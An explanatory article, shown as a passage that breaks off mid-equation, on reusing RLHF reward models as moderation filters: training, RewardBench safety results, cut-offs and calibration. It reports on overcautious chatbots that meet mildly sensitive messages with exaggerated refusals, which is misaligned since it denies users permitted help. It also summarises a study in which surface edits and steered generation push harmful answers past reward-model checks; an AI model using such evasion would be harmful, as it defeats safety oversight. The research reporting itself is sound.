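# Reward models as content moderation filters and the biases they inherit

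## What reward models and moderation filters do

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher the more likely people are to prefer that answer. Developers build reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

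A moderation filter, by contrast, either allows a text or blocks it. Some developers and researchers have nonetheless used a reward model's score to make that choice, reasoning that an answer people would dislike is probably harmful. Older moderation tools have often flagged harmless texts because the writer used a minority dialect or named a minority group, and reward models used as filters might make the same errors.

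### From two answers to one number

Developers train a reward model on preference data. For each prompt, they collect two answers, show both to a rater, and store the one the rater prefers as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". HH-RLHF, a public collection from the AI company Anthropic, holds about 160,000 training examples of this kind in two parts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, as Pant reports in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025). The rater can also be a language model, as in UltraFeedback, another common collection.

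The developer then takes a base model, meaning a pretrained language model, and swaps the part that predicts the next word for a part that outputs a single number. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

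and training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. The loss is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin, and large when the order is wrong.

The card (the public description page) of a small open model, EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, gives example scores for two answers to the prompt "What causes seasons?" A correct answer about the tilt of the Earth's axis scores −1.09, and a wrong answer, that the Earth gets closer to the Sun in summer, scores −2.31. After a small correction for scale, the difference of 1.22 corresponds to a 74% chance that a rater would prefer the correct answer. Training used only the difference between two scores, so the sign of a single score means nothing, and a good answer can score below zero.

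The labels are just as relative as the scores, so a chosen answer can be unsafe and a rejected one harmless. In the preference dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, annotations mark the safer of two answers, even when both are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to check the pairs, and the model classed the chosen answer as unsafe in 82.2% of them. One prompt asked how to hide a license plate to steal gas, and the preferred answer complied. HH-RLHF has the opposite problem, with the rejected answer classed as safe in 87.2% of pairs. These percentages are rough because they rest on one model's judgment, but they are far too large to be noise.

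A reward model's scores also depend on what its raters had to judge. A helpfulness reward model learns from raters who picked the more helpful answer and were not instructed to pick the safer one. A cost model is built the same way but learns from judgments of harm, and it gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Many public reward models combine several kinds of preference in one score.

### Labels on single texts

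Toxicity detectors are trained on a different kind of data. People read texts one at a time and label each as toxic, hateful or acceptable, and developers train a classifier to reproduce those labels. The best-known detector is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free of charge since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Perspective takes a short text without its context and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues criticize this definition at length, but raters could at least judge each text by itself, without comparing it to another.

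A guard model is a language model that developers train or prompt to label an AI system's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe under a stated policy. Meta's Llama Guard, an early and much-copied example, was trained on a fixed list of harm categories. Newer guard models take the policy as input each time they are used. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns the rule indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, without seeing the policy itself, so changing the rule means retraining the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the written policy and the content together, and return a verdict along with the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

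Many of these tools output a score, and a filter needs a decision. The cut-off is the score at which the filter switches from allowing a text to blocking it. Suppose a detector scores answers for harm from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 0.5. An answer on how to kill a frozen computer program scores 0.6, so the filter blocks it. That is a false positive, an acceptable text that the filter blocks. Politely worded instructions for secretly tracking a former partner's phone score 0.4 and get through. That is a false negative, a harmful text that the filter lets through. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 frees the computer answer and does nothing about the phone. Lowering it to 0.3 stops the phone instructions and still blocks the computer answer. No cut-off gets both right, because the scores put the two texts in the wrong order. (With a reward model the direction flips, and the filter blocks whatever scores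 too low.)

Operators sometimes accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with classifiers that caught almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model, because the company judged that helping someone build a biological weapon would be far worse than annoying biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests.

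That trade-off looks different when the false positives fall mostly on one group. The two most studied kinds of unevenness involve African American Language (AAL) and identity terms, which are words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black" that name a social group. AAL, which some studies call AAE or AAVE, is a variety of English with its own grammar and sounds that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Researchers compare it with White Mainstream English (WME), usually called standard American English. To isolate either effect, an auditor can score a matched pair of texts that differ only in dialect or in the group named. Because the two texts have the same meaning, meaning can't explain a difference in their scores.

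### Four ways to reuse a reward score

A developer who already has a reward model can press it into service as a safety tool in four ways:

- block any answer that scores below a cut-off;
- generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the best score;
- score a body of training data and throw out the part that does badly;
- retrain the reward model on harm labels, so that it becomes a classifier.

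Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, released a family of reward models that made such reuse easy. The card for one of the smaller models, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists two uses: evaluating question-answering models and supplying the reward in RLHF. The card for a larger model, reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, adds detecting potentially toxic responses "via ranking". Another of the project's cards, for a model built on a larger network, describes training comparisons that Open Assistant expected to give bad or rude sentences lower scores. The idea that a low reward signals toxicity therefore came from the makers of these models, not only from later users. However, ranking requires at least two answers to the same prompt and shows only that one is worse than another.

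Pant used the same large-v2 reward model to test which training method did most for the helpfulness and safety of OPT-350M, a small open language model from Meta. Four versions of OPT-350M answered the same 100 prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. Half of the prompts came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and contained "kill", "murder" or "rape". Pant labelled an answer to one of these prompts harmful if its score fell below −3. By this measure, 42% of the original model's 50 answers were harmless, against 48% after fine-tuning on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a difference of three answers.

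Pant chose a reward model for practical reasons. Using GPT-4 as a judge meant rate limits and dependence on a proprietary service, while ordinary toxicity classifiers seemed brittle and too tied to their own domain. A reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF looked like a sensible compromise. Pant used the labels only to grade four models and did not block any answers. But a blocking filter would turn scores into labels in the same way, by comparing the score of a single answer with a fixed threshold, without considering a second answer.

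Choosing the best of several answers is much closer to what the reward model learned to do. For example, the chatbot writes eight answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the top one. EvalForge's card approves this use and rules out cut-offs on single scores. As a safety measure, though, the method fails when all eight answers are harmful, because the user still gets one of them. It also discards seven answers when all eight are fine, so a bias against some way of writing would keep answers written that way from users, who would see no block to complain about.

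Filtering training data with reward scores is an established practice, though mostly not for safety. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists several earlier projects that selected preference pairs by the gap between the two reward scores, or by the score together with answer length, to keep the more reliable pairs. *SAFER* (2025) comes closer to a safety filter. It analyzed a reward model with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features that a person can try to interpret. GPT-4o rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and *SAFER* kept those with the highest rating. It then ranked preference pairs by how much more strongly the chosen answer showed those features than the rejected one did. The ranking does not use the final reward directly, which suggests that the researchers did not consider it a clean enough measure of safety. *Curriculum Learning*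 used no reward model. It had GPT-4o-mini select the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

Toxicity detectors have been used this way for longer. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used Perspective, and found that 29 used it to remove text from language model training data. False positives at that stage are hard to notice because the text is gone before there is a model to test.

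Retraining is the least documented of the four. The closest example is *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026), which scores explanations of why a post is hateful. *HARM* reports that existing reward models gave lower scores to explanations that spelled out the stereotype behind the post, even though a good explanation has to do that. It therefore takes a reward model that outputs separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and trains a small add-on to reweight them, partly with human labels for whether the original post was offensive. The result still ranks explanations and does not sort posts into allowed and blocked. A developer who retrained a reward model on individually labelled texts would have an ordinary classifier. It would no longer have the problem of relative labels, but it might well keep any associations left by the earlier preference training.

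### What providers use in 2026

Large providers describe using dedicated classifiers and guard models to filter text, and using a helpfulness reward model to block it seems to be rare. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a production chatbot pipeline that already used separate models for reward and moderation. The reward model was used to train the chatbot, while the moderation model detected unsafe content and helped select prompts for safety training.

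OpenAI's current safeguards, listed in its *Path to Astra* (2026), include refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and detection of misuse after the fact. For sensitive domains such as biology, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a slower guard model called Safety Reasoner examines it. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing power. OpenAI also offers outside developers a free moderation service that scores content from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories, from harassment to graphic violence. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block, and notes that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

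Other companies also let customers set the cut-off. Amazon's Bedrock service returns a severity score between 0 and 1 for each category, and AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* tells customers to choose their own threshold. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* separates built-in protections against severe harms, which nobody can switch off, from adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

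Microsoft uses its Azure AI Content Safety classifier as a moderation filter. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a filter should check the user's message, the chatbot's response, or both. On 1,250 conversations with human labels, checking only the response preserved more useful answers than either alternative, but checking both let less harm through. A reward model would also naturally check the response, since it takes a prompt and an answer as input. It has not learned to score standalone social media posts.

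Researchers have moved in the same direction as the companies. *Opir* (2026) and *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) both describe guard models built on general-purpose language models as the dominant kind of safety classifier. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists many of them, including several versions of Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, and BeaverDam, which comes from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of these tools now resemble reward models on the surface. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard model that takes a question about safety and a piece of content and returns one continuous score, but unlike with a reward model, the question specifies what the score measures.

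Guard models are built for safety, but they don't moderate all content well. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral on posts from the social network Bluesky, and neither beat general-purpose models. Llama Guard flagged harmless posts and missed harmful ones. Shieldstral, which can follow a new policy, caught most of the harmful posts but also flagged too many harmless ones. A reward model used as a filter should therefore be compared with the actual performance of these tools.

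Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective, a common choice for small projects, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Free guard models are available to replace it, but a developer who, like Pant, has little money and doesn't want to depend on a company's interface could easily pick a free reward model instead.

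## What a helpfulness score says about harm

An answer can be both helpful and harmful. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot of that name, gives the example of detailed instructions for making a bomb, which do what the user asked but are unsafe. A rater who had to pick the more helpful answer between those instructions and a polite refusal would be correct to pick the instructions. The preference data would then contain a pair in which the dangerous answer is preferred.

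### Two labels that pull apart

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how paid online workers judged helpfulness and harm in separate tasks to produce the HH-RLHF dataset. In the helpfulness task, workers asked a chatbot for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the chatbot into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse one. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

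The team then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. Refusals help explain this result. "I can't answer that" is usually the better response when a worker is trying to elicit something harmful, but usually the worse one when a worker wants help with a cover letter. A rule learned from either dataset therefore ranks many pairs in the other backwards. Models trained on a mixture handled both, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Bai and colleagues suspect that such a model first classifies the request and then scores the answer accordingly.

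They show these accuracies only as curves, but *Llama 2* gives figures for a similar case. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model built to predict which reply people find more helpful, matched 66.8% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness test and 34.2% of those in its harmlessness test.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it doubted that a single model could do well at both. Each did best on its own test, but the gap was smaller on safety. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. However, the helpfulness model's training data included safety comparisons, so its safety score doesn't show how well a model trained on helpfulness labels alone would do.

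All four figures are low partly because the two responses in many pairs were close in quality. Where raters had marked one response as significantly better, the safety model got 94.3% of the safety pairs right and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

Meta's safety labels were relative too, like those in PKU-SafeRLHF. In only 18% of the pairs was the preferred response safe and the other unsafe. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. (Meta left out pairs in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.)

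### The 2024 scores on RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the better one scores higher, so guessing gets 50%. The researchers also mention that a small reward model can filter everything a larger model writes, and they recommend judging a model used this way only on the part of the test that matches that job.

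The relevant part for a moderation filter is the safety section, which has 740 pairs in five subsets. In four subsets, the better answer is a refusal. In the fifth, which uses harmless questions with alarming words from a test called XSTest, the better answer is a real reply. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of four models got right. The Beaver reward model, trained for helpfulness, and the Beaver cost model both come from the PKU project behind PKU-SafeRLHF. The third model is Open Assistant's large-v2, which Pant used to grade answers as harmful. The fourth, ArmoRM, led the overall ranking in 2024.

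| Subset | Pairs | Better answer | Beaver reward | Beaver cost | large-v2 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | refusal | 3.0 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| Offensive requests | 100 | refusal | 28.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | refusal | 15.6 | 99.4 | 76.6 | 100.0 |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | reply | 78.8 | 35.2 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | refusal | 19.1 | 76.5 | 40.4 | 79.4 |
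| Published average | 740 | | 29.4 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 92.2 |
| Average by listed subset size | 740 | | 37.6 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 90.5 |

The last two rows differ because one can reproduce the published averages only by swapping the sizes of the two XSTest subsets. With the sizes that Lambert and colleagues list, the Beaver reward model rises to 37.6% and the cost model falls to 73.5%. The conclusion still holds, but the gap between the two models shrinks from 52 points to 36.

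For 97 of the 100 dangerous requests, the Beaver reward model gave the harmful answer a higher score than the refusal, an accuracy of 3%. Random scores would be right about 50% of the time, so the model's scores are related to harm, but in the wrong direction. Reversing them would raise accuracy to 97% on these requests but cut it from 78.8% to 21.2% on the harmless XSTest questions, because the model measures whether the answer does what the user asked.

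The cost model errs in the opposite direction. It got nearly every dangerous and offensive request right, but on almost two thirds of the harmless questions with alarming words it rated the refusal higher. A rule that always favours the refusal would get 66% of the 740 pairs right, only a few points below the cost model's 73.5%. A rule that always favours the reply would get 34%, only a few points below the reward model's 37.6%.

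Other models were just as uneven across the two kinds of request. UltraRM-13b got about 94% of the harmless questions right but no more than 30% of the dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chatbot that can also serve as a reward model, got 93% of the dangerous requests right but only 41.6% of the harmless questions. Sixteen of the models scored below 50% on safety, by the published averages. Even then, a model could do well on both kinds of request, as ArmoRM did.

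These scores are now outdated. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results when developers used the models to train chatbots. That finding concerns the whole benchmark, not specifically its safety section, but it gave researchers a good reason to build harder tests.

### Mixed training data and newer scores

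A defender of reward models would object that the Beaver reward model is an unfair test of harm detection, because PKU trained it for helpfulness and left harm to the cost model. Many public reward models learn from both helpfulness and harm data, and they detect harm much better. Bai and colleagues found the same in their mixing experiment. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that chatbots trained on both kinds of feedback were significantly more harmless than those trained on helpfulness feedback alone.

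Newer scores support this objection. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving the reward model four answers per prompt, only one of them correct, so that guessing gets 25%. On its 450 safety prompts, the models at the top of the overall ranking in June 2025 scored between 88.1% and 96.9%. The highest score came from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a dedicated reward model, and the lowest from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google has since replaced. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested AI judges on it in June.

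Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using either the Tulu collection of about 270,000 preference pairs or the Skywork collection of about 80,000. Safety scores were 5 to 9 points higher with the Skywork data for all five starting models, although the Tulu data gave better results on factual accuracy. A developer choosing a reward model by its overall score could easily miss these differences.

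A high score on the safety section of RewardBench 2 can't rule out that a filter is overcautious. Each item sets one refusal against three answers that comply, and the refusal is always correct, so a model that favoured refusals regardless of the request would score 100%. The original RewardBench included 250 harmless questions, which revealed this bias in the cost model. One prompt in the new test asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct answer is a refusal based on the risk of infection, and the three wrong ones explain how to build it. Many people would call a filter that blocked those explanations overcautious.

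It is also unclear how well the safety scores predict anything outside the benchmark. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, and found that the results correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' overall RewardBench 2 scores. But those tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and none measured safety.

Training on mixed data doesn't guarantee a good result either. Open Assistant's large-v2, which was trained partly on HH-RLHF, scored 75.1% on the old safety section but only 40.4% on Do Not Answer, a set of questions that chatbots should decline. It agreed with the human labels on 56.4% of pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Those labels are noisy, so the model may be somewhat better than that, but its score is still weak evidence that an answer is harmful.

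### Errors to expect from a filter

All of these tests compare answers to the same prompt, and none sets a cut-off score. They can show the likely direction of a filter's errors, but not how many texts it would wrongly block or let through.

The most worrying error is passing a well-written harmful answer. The evidence for this error is strong for models trained on helpfulness alone, since the Beaver reward model preferred the harmless answer for only 3% of dangerous requests. That figure doesn't apply to models trained on mixed data, which make the error less often, though large-v2 still preferred the harmful answer for 18 of the 100 dangerous requests.

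Polished writing can also hide faults unrelated to danger. Bai and colleagues describe two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is long, confident and subtly wrong about the numbers of electors. Their reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. In each of the three worst mistakes on that test, a sophisticated-sounding answer scored above an honest admission of ignorance.

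The same example suggests that a filter would block curt but harmless answers. "I'm sorry but I don't know" can't hurt anyone, but it scored far below the misleading answer, so a cut-off between the two would block it and let the misinformation through. This is an inference from a handful of pairs, since none of these studies counted how many short, harmless answers a given cut-off would block.

Refusals can be rated too low or too high, depending on the training data. A filter based on the Beaver reward model might well block a chatbot's refusal to help with a crime. Overrating refusals is a less obvious problem. Bai and colleagues noticed it when early versions of their chatbot answered any mildly sensitive message with exaggerated caution, for instance by telling users who voiced any displeasure to seek therapy. They attribute this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Workers always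 picked the more harmful response and continued the conversation from there, so the reward model was trained on plenty of bad behaviour and hardly any thoughtful replies to difficult requests. A bare refusal was enough for a very good score. In a filter, careful, useful answers on sensitive topics could score below the cut-off while an empty refusal passes. The cost model's 35.2% on harmless questions is the best available measurement of this tendency, though it too comes from comparing pairs.

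Length also affects scores. One RewardBench subset pairs a stronger chatbot's answers with a weaker chatbot's answers of about the same average length. Large-v2 got 41.1% of those pairs right, compared with 99.0% and 96.8% on two similar subsets that don't control for length. The chatbots that wrote the answers also differ between the subsets, so length may not explain the whole drop, but it very likely explains some of it. Not all reward models have this weakness, since more than ten scored above 90% on the length-controlled pairs.

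Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, tested surface changes on safety data. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF and PKU's BeaverTails, then had a language model edit the test answers by padding them with extra words, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words. The reward models ranked fewer pairs correctly after these edits. The researchers also used the reward model's scores to steer a text generator towards harmful answers that scored well. Even random edits to harmful answers sometimes raised their scores enough to fool the model. Anyone who can query a filter many times could try such edits.

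Neither study tested headings or bullet points in harmful answers, so the effect of such formatting on a safety filter is still unknown. Researchers have also used RewardBench texts to test dialect, another surface feature.

### Text that people write themselves

A moderation filter on a forum or social network mostly judges text that isn't a chatbot's answer, and reward models have seen little of it in training. Bai and colleagues trained theirs only on answers from language models. They think this may be why its scores for the election example were so wrong, since people at Anthropic had written both answers by hand. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chatbot it scores changes, so Meta kept collecting comparisons from the latest version. A reader's comment under a news story differs more from the training data than a new version of the same chatbot does,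 so it can surely cause the same problem.

A post also has no prompt, so the developer has to leave that part of the input blank or invent one, such as "Write a comment about this article". The score will depend partly on that choice.

The limited evidence on text written by people concerns popularity. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs Reddit comments and uses readers' votes to decide which is better. Lambert and colleagues found that large-v2 picked the better comment in 33.8% of pairs, compared with 70.9% on Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. Several other models scored around 80% on the Reddit pairs, so the task is learnable. But upvotes are a poor guide to what a moderator should remove, and none of the benchmarks described here contains standalone posts labelled for harm.

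The most encouraging result comes from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a few thousand conversations between people and another AI system in which each reply is labeled harmful or not harmful. Bai and colleagues found that the reward models scored the harmful replies significantly lower, even though they had not trained on that system's output. So what a model learns from mixed data can carry over to unfamiliar text, at least when the text is a chatbot's reply.

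Bai and colleagues considered using their reward models to reject harmful requests, and also tried a method that needs no harmful examples. They measured how far each request was from ordinary requests for help in the network's internal representation, and treated distant ones as suspicious. This separated most of the harmful requests from the ordinary ones, because the familiar requests were also the harmless ones. On a forum, the method would probably flag nearly everything, since friendly and abusive posts alike look nothing like requests to a chatbot.

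## Turning a ranking score into a decision to block

A filter compares the score of a single answer with a fixed cut-off. This works only if a score of 1.5 means roughly the same thing for every prompt, and the usual way of training reward models does nothing to ensure that.

### Why the score has no fixed zero

The Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and add to every score some amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$. For each training pair, the new difference is

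$$\big(r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

A reward model that scored every answer about chemistry ten points higher would fit the preference data just as well, because the added points cancel out in the loss.

Suppose prompt A asks for something dangerous, and the harmful answer scores 2 while a refusal scores 3. Prompt B is an ordinary question with two safe answers, which score −1 and −2. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, and each pair adds the same small amount to the loss (about 0.31). But blocking the harmful answer requires a cut-off above 2, which also blocks both safe answers to prompt B.

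Subtracting 5 from both scores for prompt A gives the harmful answer −3 and the refusal −2. The loss hasn't changed, but a cut-off of −2.5 now blocks the harmful answer and passes the other three. The preference data gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) write in *Poolwise* that such a shift affects accepting everything above a single cut-off and keeping the top-scoring part of a dataset. It doesn't affect picking the best of several answers to one prompt, because all their scores move together. The pairs in RewardBench can't reveal the problem, since a model could rank every pair correctly and still be useless with a cut-off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises developers to add a separate calibration step before using reward scores as a safety gate.

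### How comparable scores are in practice

One could argue that baseline scores vary little between prompts in real reward models, even though they could. The same weights score every prompt, so a good answer to one question should get a score fairly similar to that of a good answer to another.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used six public reward models to score four answers to each of 378 prompts, and kept the top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts. The kept answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This lowered the average rating of the kept answers for all six models,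 by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and by at least 0.15 for the three models trained only on pairwise preferences. If the differences between prompts were only noise, subtracting them should have improved the selection. So the part of the score shared by answers to the same prompt, which the loss leaves free, carries some information about quality.

Other results in the same paper are less reassuring. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings showed no tendency for some prompts to have better answers than others, yet differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in reward scores. All 17 models tested also gave lower scores on average to answers to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), although people rated those answers about equally helpful. A fixed cut-off would therefore be more likely to block answers to long prompts.

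Cut-offs also transferred unevenly. A cut-off that blocked 70% of the answers on one half of HelpSteer blocked 65% to 74% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, it blocked only 40% to 54% for five of the six models. Some of that drop was probably justified, because the answers came from different sources and those that passed were still about as helpful on average.

The conversation around an answer affects its score even more. Removing the earlier turns moved the score of the final answer by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. Attaching an unrelated prompt lowered the six models' scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and the choice of unrelated prompt affected the score about as much as the choice of answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to score forum posts under an invented prompt.

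All of these measurements concern helpfulness. They show that scores are partly comparable across prompts, but not whether a cut-off would separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

### What calibration can repair

A filter is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often texts turn out to be harmful. For example, about 20% of the texts to which it assigns a 20% chance of harm should be harmful. The simplest way to calibrate a reward model is to have people label a sample of texts as harmful or acceptable, then fit a curve from score to probability. The developer would then know what error rates to expect at each cut-off, at least for texts like those in the sample.

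A single curve can't fix the example above, though, because the correction has to differ between prompts. If lower scores always mean a higher probability of harm, the harmful answer to prompt A will still look safer than both answers to prompt B.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) tested such a correction in document search. A language model judged documents for each query, and the paper compared probabilities based on Bradley–Terry scores with 486,750 of the model's yes-or-no answers on explicit criteria. The probabilities were off by 0.371 on average when they ignored differences of scale between queries. Allowing for those differences cut the error to 0.017. A developer with only preference data can't make the correction this way, because the data contain no yes-or-no answers.

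Research on the calibration of reward models usually doesn't test whether a score can serve as a cut-off for harm. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures how well models predict which of four answers is best. *WildReward* (2026) finds that the ranking of two answers is more reliable when the gap between their scores is larger. Accuracy rose to 87% on the half of the pairs with the widest gaps. Both tests compare answers to the same prompt, so a model could do well on them without having a usable cut-off.

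### Cut-offs chosen by inspection

Pant's study of OPT-350M used a score of −3 as the cut-off for harmful answers to the violent prompts. For 50 ordinary prompts, any answer that scored above −2 on the same scale counted as helpful. Pant chose both cut-offs by looking through sample outputs, in which harmful answers consistently scored below −4 and benign ones mostly between −2 and +1. Pant did not check the cut-offs against a separate set of human labels, so their error rates are unknown.

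The keywords "kill", "murder" and "rape" were supposed to identify clearly harmful requests, but they would also match a question about how to kill weeds and miss a request for help with fraud.

The bigger problem is that a low score could mean an answer was useless rather than harmful. The original OPT-350M's answers to the ordinary prompts averaged −2.89, just above the −3 cutoff for harmful. Pant explains that some of these answers were empty, incomplete or irrelevant, and that the reward model tends to score such answers very low. If Pant had applied it to the ordinary prompts too, the cutoff would probably have marked a good number of merely bad answers as harmful.

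The results also depend heavily on the exact threshold. On the violent prompts, the four versions of OPT-350M had nearly the same average score, from −3.52 to −3.68. The version trained only with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, had the second-highest average but the smallest share of answers above −3, at 36%. The version that combined DPO with ordinary fine-tuning had the lowest average but the second-largest share, at 44%. With 50 answers per version, a slightly different threshold could easily change the order of the shares.

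### Giving zero a meaning

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, solved the problem of the missing zero by collecting one more kind of label. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers separately for harm and for helpfulness. The Beaver cost model, which caught nearly all the dangerous requests in RewardBench, comes from this project.

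Let $C(x,y)$ be the cost of an answer, and let $y_w$ now be the more harmful answer of a pair. The label $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The loss is

$$L_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the familiar ranking loss. The second part depends on each cost separately and is small only if harmful answers have costs above zero and harmless answers have costs below it. Adding $c(x)$ to all the costs for a prompt doesn't change the first part but does change the second, so training now determines where zero is. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing every answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is always zero. In the earlier example, the harmful answer to prompt A would get a positive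 cost and the other three answers negative costs, so a cut-off at zero would classify all four correctly.

In three rounds of training, the cost models put 85% to 96% of test answers on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74% to 76% of pairs correctly.

The project's reward models had no such labels. In the second and third rounds, they instead had a small penalty on large scores, which makes training more stable. The penalty discourages arbitrary shifts by pulling scores towards zero, whether or not the answers are harmful. If a network could shift each prompt's scores freely, the penalty would centre them on zero for every prompt. The harmful answer to prompt A and the weaker safe answer to prompt B would then both score −0.5.

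#### The objection to the ranking term

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the cost model is still trained partly with a ranking loss. When both answers in a pair are harmless, that loss raises the cost of whichever one the annotators considered slightly worse. They argue that this pressure can outweigh the label and push a harmless answer's cost above zero, onto the unsafe side, because $K$ answers to one prompt have only $K$ labels but form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The ranking pressure therefore grows faster than the pressure from the labels as $K$ increases. In their worked example, a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always judge a second harmless answer to be slightly more harmful. With about five answers, the second one ends up with a cost of +0.1.

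They are right that ranking raises the cost of harmless answers, but the example miscounts the labels. In the loss that Dai and colleagues give, every pair includes the labels of both its answers, so an answer that appears in ten pairs has its label counted ten times. With one label per comparison, the second answer's cost $C_2$ has to minimise

$$-\log \sigma(C_2 + 0.9) - \log \sigma(-C_2)$$
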